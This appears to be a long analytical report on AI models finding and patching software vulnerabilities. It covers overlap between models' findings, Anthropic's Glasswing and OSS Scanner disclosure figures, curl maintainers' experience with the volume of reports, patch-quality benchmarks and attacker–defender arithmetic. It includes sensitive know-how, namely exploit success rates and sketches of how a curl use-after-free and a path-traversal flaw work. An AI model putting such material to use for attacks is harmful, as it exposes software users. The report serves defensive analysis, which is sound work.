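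Newer models also rank differently from test to test. GPT-5.6 Terra came last in Ethiack's test because of poor recall, but in Semgrep's IDOR test it beat Sol on both precision and recall. Mythos led Echo's comparison but came 15th of 17 on recall for IDORs. Kouliaridis and colleagues (2026) also found no consistent winner among 11 models. Differences in harness and scoring explain some of these reversals, so the reversals don't prove that each model has a fixed speciality.

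Semgrep's whole-file runs are better evidence of that, because the prompt and scoring stayed the same and each model had eight attempts at each file. If any mention of the right function counts as a find, Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD flaw in seven runs and the OpenBSD flaw in none, while Qwen3.6-Plus found the FreeBSD flaw in one run and the OpenBSD flaw in all eight. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. A team that reran either model would usually have missed the same flaw again.

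### What this suggests about Echo's lists

Low recall alone could have produced an overlap as small as Echo's. In Semgrep's IDOR test, recall was 24.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.7% for GLM-5.3 and 13.9% for a close relative of Mythos 5.1. This calculation assumes that three models with these recalls search the same code, and that a flaw found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the others. Of every 121 flaws found by at least one model, about 101 would then be found by only one, 19 by two and one by all three, which is close to Echo's counts of 100, 20 and 1.

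A match this close is partly luck. Semgrep's figures cover one class of flaw in other code and have the problems described above, and Echo's 121 include false positives. But Semgrep's figures come from a list of known flaws, not from the overlap among Echo's models, so they lend some independent support to the earlier estimate that each of those models reported about 16% of the flaws present.

The April tests suggest that much of the missing 84% was a failure of search, which is also consistent with GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol missing the npm crash that Mythos reported. Suppose a model reaches 32% of flaws while looking for the right kind of attack, and recognises half of those, giving it a recall of 16%. If a better harness led it to every flaw in this way, recall would rise to 50% without improving the model itself. Three such models would then all agree on 14% of their combined findings instead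 of 1%.

How agents divide the work can also affect what they find. PentesterLab describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for flaws. The agents could use a shared forum, choose their own targets and review one another's findings. They found many flaws that agents working alone on assigned parts of the code had missed, and the two sets of findings overlapped surprisingly little.

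Overlap can also be low when every finding has been checked by hand. Aikido paid the security consultancy Doyensec to compare its product with one from a competitor, XBOW, on two open-source applications. Aikido reports that the products found 49 and 31 vulnerabilities, all validated by a senior researcher, and that they had only three in common, or 4% of the 77 distinct flaws. Aikido's product reads the source code and XBOW's attacks the running application from outside, so the two were searching in different places.

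Echo could measure how much of the disagreement it found arose because the models looked at different code. For each of the 100 findings that only one model made, it could show the relevant function to the other two models and ask what was wrong with it. If they usually recognised the flaw, a harness that sent agents to more of the code would make the models' findings more alike. If they didn't, a team would need to use the different models. Echo would also have to include repaired versions of the functions, because a model that calls everything vulnerable would otherwise pass.

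## Checking and fixing at scale

A team can raise recall with extra runs, a second model or a better harness, but each also leaves people with more findings to check and fix. The largest public record of that work comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. About 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code, while Anthropic used it to search open-source projects and report flaws to their maintainers.

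### From 23,019 candidates to 97 fixes

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May 2026, and the latest on its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) date from 2 November. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model reported, before anyone checked it.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
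| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

Anthropic used Mythos to search more than 1,000 projects in the first period. The dashboard text quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, shows that 281 of them had received reports. Help Net Security mistakenly gave 281 as the number of projects searched.

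The largest backlog is at the first check. Between May and November, the outside firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day. About 28,000 others remained that the firms had not reviewed and Anthropic had not sent out. At the same pace, reviewing those would take almost three years, even if the models found nothing new.

A second backlog has formed between review and reporting. In May, reviewers had confirmed 1,259 more findings than Anthropic had passed on to maintainers after review, and by November the gap was 4,147. Some of these are duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic also says it lacks the capacity to report everything its reviewers confirm.

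Maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without details. Anthropic had already given three explanations: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, some fixes are released without a public notice and so aren't counted, and many maintainers are overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

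The first explanation is now much weaker. Even if all 629 fixes were for reports sent by 22 May, they would cover only about 40% of those reports. Some of the rest, however, were duplicates that Anthropic later withdrew.

At first, outsiders could check very little of this. Garrity, writing for the security company VulnCheck, reported that Anthropic's public ledger showed only 27 fixed findings, although Anthropic had cited 88 published advisories. By November the dashboard listed more than 90 public CVE records.

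### What the 90.8% measures

Anthropic sends the most severe candidates to its reviewers first, so the 1,900 reviewed by May were not a random sample. Mythos had rated about 92% of those reviewed High or Critical, compared with 27% of all candidates. Echo, which compiled the figures that Help Net Security reported, warned that the 90.8% rate of real vulnerabilities may apply only to the best candidates. If half of the 21,119 unreviewed candidates were real, the rate for the whole list would be 53%.

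Some evidence suggests the drop isn't that steep. Subtracting the severe candidates from the May totals leaves about 148 reviewed candidates with lower ratings, of which about 139 (94%) were real. The overall rate also rose as the number of reviews tripled. It would probably have fallen if the firms had started with the easiest cases. But those 148 are less than 1% of the lower-rated candidates, and nobody has published how Anthropic or the firms chose them.

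The rate also depends on what counts as a real bug. The reviewers confirm a finding if they can reproduce it and judge it genuine. Their total includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

Severity ratings allow a closer comparison with Echo's test. Of 1,752 candidates that Mythos had rated High or Critical, reviewers confirmed 1,094 (62%) as High or Critical. In Echo's test, 31 of 55 (56%) kept a severe rating, which is compatible with 62% given the small sample. Anthropic's 90.8% is therefore higher than Echo's 56% mostly because it measures whether a bug exists, while Echo's figure measures whether the bug is as severe as the model claimed.

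Maintainers and independent raters were stricter still. Help Net Security compared ratings for 27 flaws that had CVE numbers. Mythos had rated eight Critical, and only one kept that rating. Of the 14 ratings that changed, 13 went down. Mythos described a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs long business processes, as letting an attacker control other customers' workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need to control an area of the server that held a privileged internal credential.

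Other users have had more false positives. The security company Palo Alto Networks had a false-positive rate of about 30% when it used Mythos and two other models on its own products, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. The rate fell after the company taught the models about the systems they were searching.

### What curl's maintainers found

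curl is an open-source tool and library for transferring data, with more than 20 billion installations in phones, cars, games consoles and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes what happens to the reports it receives, so outsiders can follow them past the point where Anthropic's figures stop.

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes how someone with access to Mythos used it to analyse curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report, which Stenberg received on 6 May 2026, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated Low. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

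The analysis also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg still called the hype around Mythos "primarily marketing". Earlier AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledged that these tools ran first, when the easy bugs were still there to find.

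Curl had many more vulnerabilities than the one Mythos found. The next release fixed 18, including one that dated from March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. At most one of the 18 was the flaw from the Mythos analysis, and most of the others were presumably in the code when Mythos searched it. The October release fixed another 22. By mid-November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl for the year.

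One of the flaws fixed in October was among the worst in curl for years. An Anthropic researcher reported it on 15 September, using the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl freed the memory describing the transfer but kept a pointer to it. curl could then fill the same memory with data from the server and run the attacker's code. This requires an upload of about the right size and a particular memory layout, which varies between systems, so a crash is more likely. The curl team rated the flaw High rather than Critical and brought the release forward by two weeks.

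After that find, curl joined the OSS Scanner programme, and on 5 November it received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. Anthropic's analysis had rated 44 of them Low and one Medium. The table gives the maintainers' verdicts from *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026).

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all Low | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
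| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem in the code, almost exactly the share that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed in May. But the maintainers considered only five to be vulnerabilities, so the security team did not need to see most of the reports. One project can't show how often this happens elsewhere. curl had also recently raised its bar for a Low rating, so the maintainers might have counted more of the same reports as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

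### More reports than people

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week, and a team of seven assessed them (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). For a time in October 2026, it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October.

The content of the reports has also changed. Invented flaws and faked crashes were a large part of the problem until early 2026, and curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January to discourage them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that such reports have practically disappeared since the spring. Most reports now describe something real and include a working demonstration. These take longer to process, because a maintainer can dismiss an invented function in minutes but has to think about a real oddity. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), estimate that each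 report takes hours to days, with better reports taking longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick.

Many of the oddities come from combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. The curl project can't ignore them, because if it refuses a CVE number for a true vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else may assign one. Each CVE creates work for companies around the world that have curl installed.

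The curl project handled no vulnerability reports in July except those from paying customers, and its maintainers judged the break a success. Since 26 October it has asked people to file Low and Medium reports publicly and only High and Critical ones privately. This lets anyone help assess the less severe reports, though each report still takes as much work. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that the change also gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws.

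Several people run the same tools on curl, so duplicate reports add to the load. Duplicates can be common even with the low overlap in Echo's test. If 20 people search the same code and each search has an independent 16% chance of finding a given flaw, about 85% of the flaws will reach the maintainers at least twice. Anthropic's own programme also produces duplicates. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November, mainly because many of the findings it had reported duplicated one another.

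The flood coincided with cuts to long-standing rewards for finding flaws. In March 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, the longest-running programme of its kind for open source. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Node.js then paused its own bounty because it had lost that funding. Bounties made sense when finding flaws was the scarce skill. The curl project's bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, but it paid nothing for the time maintainers spent on reports they rejected.

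### Half an hour per finding

Companies pay for that time directly. Contrast Security estimated the bill for the 3,560 findings from its $315 scan of 1.8 million lines:

- A security engineer costs about $150,000 a year, or $72 an hour.
- At half an hour each, checking a finding costs $36.
- Checking all 3,560 takes 1,780 hours, most of a working year, and costs about $128,000.

On these figures, checking costs about 400 times as much as searching. The arithmetic is right, but the ratio assumes that an engineer reads every finding and spends half an hour on each.

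A plausible report may take more than half an hour to check. If each took four hours, which is at the low end of Stenberg's experience, the checking would cost more than $1 million. An obviously mistaken report, such as the SQL injection that Contrast's scanner reported in a query built from a fixed value, probably takes less than half an hour.

The second assumption is much weaker, and Contrast concedes that many findings don't merit a check. The table shows how the cost changes if software sorts the list first. Its last two rows use the proportions from Echo's test, in which 121 of 446 findings passed a filter and 42 of those then had a working proof of concept.

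| What an engineer reads | Findings | Cost at $36 each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,560 | about $128,000 |
| Only those the scanner rated high-severity | 1,000 | $36,000 |
| Only those that pass a filter like Echo's | 966 | about $35,000 |
| Only severe ones with a working proof of concept | 335 | about $12,000 |

These savings are rough estimates. Contrast found that most of its scanner's output was noise, so fewer findings might survive, and Echo has not published what its filter and tests cost to run. The cheapest option would also miss flaws, because nobody would read the findings rated below High or the real, severe ones that the testing model failed to exploit.

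In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, SRLabs recommends a similar filter, advising teams to start work on a finding only if it comes with a small reproduction, a failing test or an argument that an attacker can reach the code. This moves much of the effort from the people who receive reports to those who send them.

Automated testing still can't replace all human checking. All 45 November reports to curl came with files to reproduce the problem, yet the maintainers had to judge each one and decided that 40 were not vulnerabilities. A proof of concept shows that the program misbehaves under certain conditions, but someone who knows how people use the program has to decide whether those conditions ever arise.

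Even if checking were free, many companies would have more flaws than they could fix. According to Markovic, the average application that Contrast monitors has 106 known findings in the company's own code, and its developers fix 3.4 a month. At that rate, they would need about two and a half years to clear the list, assuming no new findings arrived. If only 1% of the 3,560 findings were real, fixing those would take another ten months.

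Organisations with paid staff and control over their own code can fix vulnerabilities faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that business customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks, while open-source maintainers had fixed 97 by the same date.

### A blocked exploit and a full repair

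If models could write reliable patches, maintainers would have less fixing to do. Many of the November reports to curl included suggested patches. Stenberg found a few almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. The patch in the completely wrong report would have replaced correct code in curl with code that contained the vulnerability the report described.

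In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a password manager company, tested patching on harder cases. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. They chose flaws whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Some runs allowed one attempt, some let the model check its work and try again, and others let it explore freely.

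*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, reports that the models patched flaws successfully 26.0% of the time. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program does. In 53.9% of cases, the models left the vulnerability in place, added a new one or did both. The remaining 20% of patches presumably fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour.

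The security consultancy Trail of Bits replied in September that the benchmark was misleading. Some prompts had included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and 1Password had used only the default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits then found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) stopped the exploit supplied with the flaw, excluding cases where the model seemed to have used the official fix.

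The invented archive library shows how both numbers can be right. The supplied exploit is a file named "../../config/users.txt". One patch rejects names that begin with "../", which stops that file but not "photos/../../../config/users.txt". Another rejects every name that contains "..", which stops both attacks but refuses a harmless file called "draft..txt". Both patches would count towards the 86% but not the 26%.

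If the two figures cover roughly the same patches, about 60% of them stopped the supplied exploit without fully fixing the vulnerability. Trail of Bits itself warned that 86% greatly overstates the repair rate. A partial fix can be a bigger problem than it sounds for a popular project, because outsiders now use their own models to look for what each newly published fix missed. Stenberg has seen this happen with curl.

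The 26% figure also has problems. It partly measures how models cope with bad instructions, because Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately varied how correct and complete the instructions were to imitate how real developers write them. The same two models also graded the patches, and the researchers averaged their scores. Neither number shows how often the models would have fully repaired these flaws with correct instructions and permission to test, and both models now have successors.

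Most vulnerabilities are also easier to fix than the six in this test. Wheeler notes that models can be especially good at small repairs confined to one place once told what is wrong. 1Password's researchers argue that, for complex flaws, a reviewer who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could usually have written one. If so, a model saves little work on these flaws even when its patch is right.

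PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, gives a less disputed estimate. It includes steps to counter models remembering the official fixes, and it checks that each patch removes the underlying flaw and leaves the program working. According to Wheeler, agents succeeded about half the time. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, or about 126, while 146 were solved by at least one agent. The other agents therefore fixed about 20 flaws that the best one did not. To benefit, a team would have to run several agents on the same flaw and then work out which patch was right.

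## When attackers and defenders use different models

Because its three models disagreed, Echo warns that a company can fix every flaw one model reports and still be open to an attacker who uses another. The release, as IT Business Net reprinted it, adds that attackers can use the same models as defenders. The seriousness of the risk depends on how likely the defender's model is to find a flaw that the attacker's model has found, and Echo gives no figure for that.

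### The chance that the defender has the same flaw

The figures below are this report's own calculations from Echo's counts. The lists averaged 47.67 findings each, and two lists shared 7.67 findings on average, or about 16%.

If the attacker and the defender each run a different one of these models once, any given finding on the attacker's list has about a 16% chance of also being on the defender's. If the defender runs both models the attacker didn't use, the chance is about 30%, because 43 of the 143 entries on the three lists also appear on at least one other list.

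The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Echo's tests confirmed 31 severe findings, or roughly three to six per model per project. Suppose an attacker has found five such flaws in a library, and the defender has fixed every flaw it found.

| Chance that the defender found a given flaw | Chance that at least one of the five remains |
|---|---|
| 16% (one other model) | more than 99.9% |
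| 30% (both other models) | 99.8% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 90% | 41% |

The table assumes that the defender's chance of finding each of the five flaws doesn't depend on whether it finds the others. If so, an attacker with several flaws usually has at least one that the defender missed, even when the two sides' lists mostly agree.

The 16% and 30% are for potential issues, not confirmed flaws. Echo has not published how much the models overlapped on the 31 confirmed severe findings, so for those the chances could be anywhere from zero to about 42% with one other model, and from zero to about 79% with both.

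### More runs on either side

Both figures also assume that each model is run only once, although either side can run a model as often as it can afford. The next table shows how the defender's chance of matching one of the attacker's findings grows as the defender repeatedly runs a different model from the attacker's. It uses the three sets of assumptions that fitted Echo's counts earlier.

| Assumption | One run | Five runs | Ten runs |
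|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models, equal flaws | 16% | 58% | 83% |
| Each model has a speciality | 16% | 48% | 69% |
| Easier and harder flaws | 18% | 57% | 75% |

Ten GLM-5.3 runs would still cost less than one Mythos run. But running the defender's model more times doesn't help with flaws it can never find, and none of the three assumptions includes such flaws.

The attacker can repeat runs too. Under the equal-model estimate of 296 possible findings, if the attacker and defender each do one run, the attacker has about 40 findings that the defender lacks. If both do five runs, the number rises to about 72, because the attacker adds findings faster than the defender matches them. If both do ten, it falls back to about 42. The defender clearly gains only by searching more than the attacker. If the defender did ten runs and the attacker did one, the attacker would have about eight findings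 that the defender lacks.

Attackers and defenders also differ in how much work their findings create. An attacker can try findings until one works and ignore the rest, while a defender has to check the whole list, write patches and get users to install them. But a company can search its own code before releasing it, and anyone who reports a flaw in open-source software helps every defender.

### How often people found the same flaws before AI

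Security researchers call it rediscovery, or a bug collision, when two parties find the same vulnerability independently. They studied it mainly because governments keep some vulnerabilities secret for spying. The more often others find the same flaws, the more this secrecy puts a government's own citizens at risk.

Two studies from 2017 gave quite different rates of rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. It estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile within a year. The rate was below 1% over 90 days and about 40% over the full 14 years. On average, a vulnerability went undisclosed for 6.9 years after the group first found it.

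In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted the flaws that more than one party had reported, and estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the rate was about 14% after 60 days and 20% after 90.

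The studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that skilled people had chosen to keep secret and turn into exploits, and checked whether those flaws had since become publicly known. Herr and colleagues counted people who reported flaws to the same few projects, often for a reward, and who may well look in the same places. Both studies probably missed some rediscoveries, since there is no record when a second finder tells nobody, and people mostly stop reporting a flaw once a fix is out.

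When rediscovery is rare, fixing one flaw seldom takes anything away from an attacker. Suppose some code has 296 flaws and the attacker knows 48 of them. If the defender fixes one at random, it has about a 16% chance of removing one the attacker knows, so it needs about six fixes to remove one. If both sides had found the same 48 flaws, every fix would remove one. Low rediscovery does help defenders while maintainers prepare a fix for a privately reported flaw, because attackers are less likely to know about it already.

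Echo's 16% would imply far more rediscovery in practice than the similar rate that Herr and colleagues found, because it is the chance that one particular search finds a given flaw, whereas the 2017 rates cover everyone who was looking for a whole year. If ten people each ran an independent search with a 16% chance, at least one of them would find the flaw 83% of the time. AI models could therefore make rediscovery much more common than it was in 2017, even if any two of them mostly disagree. The duplicate reports that curl and Anthropic have dealt with also suggest this. However, three libraries are much easier to search thoroughly than a browser, so the increase may be smaller in larger programs.

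### An attacker who runs GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 matters here because it is open-weight, so no provider sees attackers' requests, limits the number of runs or can close their accounts.

It is also good at the second half of an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit for it, and points out that an attacker needs both. Anthropic tested the second skill and published the results on 29 September 2026. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the scores:

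| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in V8 (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Full takeover of a program's execution, 100 tasks from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

Gaps this small could easily be chance. On the second test, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

Anthropic's 12% for GLM-5.3 is compatible with the 54.4% that Z.ai reported on ExploitBench, because Anthropic's figure counts only complete exploits, while the benchmark, according to Epoch AI, awards up to 16 points per flaw for partial progress. If the 410 attempts were split evenly across the benchmark's 41 flaws, there were ten at each, and GLM-5.3's 50 successes could come from as few as five flaws. The totals don't show whether Mythos Preview succeeded on the same ones.

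ExploitBench gives the model a description of the flaw, so these scores don't measure whether GLM-5.3 finds the same flaws as other models. They matter more for flaws that are already public. Once a project publishes a fix, attackers can study it and attack users who haven't installed it. This works whichever model found the flaw, so disagreement between models doesn't affect it, but a downloadable model that writes exploits can make it faster.

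Defenders had about a four-month lead. Mythos Preview went to selected partners on 7 April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, giving selected security partners access first, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. That matches an estimate by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and put it four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks.

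There is little public evidence of harm so far. The hosting company Donweb's article *GLM-5.3* reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. But attackers rarely reveal their tools, and a flaw found with GLM-5.3 looks the same as one found by hand.

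Defenders can run the attacker's model too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. This may be the cheapest answer to Echo's warning. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, a second run of GLM-5.3 repeated, on average, 68% of the first run's confirmed findings. If that rate applied to Echo's projects, a defender who spent $22 on GLM-5.3 would find about two thirds of what an attacker found with it. A defender who spent $333 on Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol would find about 30% of what that attacker found. The real overlap between two GLM-5.3 users would probably be below 68%, since the attacker would use a different harness and instructions.

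### What happened when large vendors got Mythos first

Project Glasswing allows a test outside the laboratory, because it let a few large companies use Mythos Preview while attackers could not. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studies whether this early access helped defenders. The data cover all 176,384 vulnerabilities that received a CVE number and became public between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 listed only in China's national database.

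Mosk compared 13 Glasswing companies that had access to Mythos, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese companies. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies from all its models, so none could have joined later. The main comparison runs from six months before the launch to six months after it. Mosk attributes any growth in the Glasswing companies' disclosures beyond that of the Chinese companies to Mythos. This works only if disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups. The groups' disclosures did not clearly diverge before the Glasswing companies got access, and a test using a false launch date one year earlier found no effect.

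Disclosures by the companies with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or about 36 more vulnerabilities per company per month. The estimate is rough because there are only 13 such companies, and anything from 40% to 240% is plausible. High-impact vulnerabilities rose more, to about two and a half times the earlier level. Relative to 26 large companies outside China, the rise in disclosures was only about 40%. That comparison stops in May, before any of the 26 could have gained access, so it misses the summer, when disclosures rose most.

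Mosk identified the flaws attackers had used from two catalogues of known attacks, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one from VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese companies. Most of the fall was in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when they become public.

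The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change detectably relative to the large companies outside China, so the lower share doesn't mean that attacks fell by two thirds. Mosk explains the lower share as dilution. In round numbers, if attackers exploit 7 of 400 vulnerabilities in a month, the share is 1.75%. If companies then disclose 900 and attackers still exploit 7, the share falls to 0.8%.

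Mosk calls the fall "suggestive rather than established". It was not significant compared with the Chinese companies over three months, or with the large companies elsewhere over one month. Known attacks on Chinese products also take longer to come to light, and in the main window only eight of the Chinese companies' vulnerabilities had a recorded attack within three months, compared with 59 of the Glasswing companies'. The estimates of the number of attacks rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall.

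The study found no sign that the extra disclosures made things worse by showing attackers where to look. Relative to the large companies outside China, public exploit code grew about as fast as disclosures, but known attacks did not. The companies also fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before.

### What this says about attackers with other models

The study provides little evidence about attackers using a model like GLM-5.3, mainly because of the period it covers. The one-month figures include vulnerabilities published up to August 2026, and the three-month figures stop at June. GLM-5.3's weights came out in August at the earliest. Until then, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which scored 21.4 on ExploitBench in US government tests, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Mosk expects the balance to depend on both sides' capabilities once attackers have comparable models.

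Low overlap would explain why the number of attacks did not change, since defenders could fix thousands of flaws without fixing many that attackers were using. But other explanations fit equally well. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those months, so any benefit from the fixes would come later. The effect could also be too small to detect, because the Glasswing companies have only about four zero-days a month, or 24 in six months. If the extra fixes had removed 16% of them, as Echo's figure for two different models would suggest, about 20 would have remained, and a difference of four is well within ordinary variation.

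The results for outside researchers are more informative about overlap. These researchers, many of whom earn bug bounties, did not get Mythos Preview through the programme. Outside reports of flaws in the Glasswing companies' products still roughly tripled after the launch, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024. So while the companies were searching with Mythos, others could still find plenty of flaws, and an attacker could have found some of them too. However, Mosk does not report which tools the newcomers used, and some outside reports may have come from organisations that did have access to Mythos.

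Established researchers also changed where they looked for flaws. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code outside China. An earlier trend may explain part of the drop. If attackers shifted in the same way, they would target software whose makers had no such model, and a study of attacks on the 13 companies would miss the shift.

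Money may also explain part of the rise. Epoch AI notes that Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them. If so, an attacker with a weaker model and a large budget could be more dangerous than the benchmark scores suggest.

Anthropic and its partners could directly measure how often their models find the same flaws that attackers use. Whenever an attack using a new zero-day comes to light, they could check whether and when one of their models had reported the flaw. At four zero-days a month, they would have about 48 cases after a year. If the models had reported only eight of these before the attacks came to light, that would support Echo's warning with evidence from real attacks.
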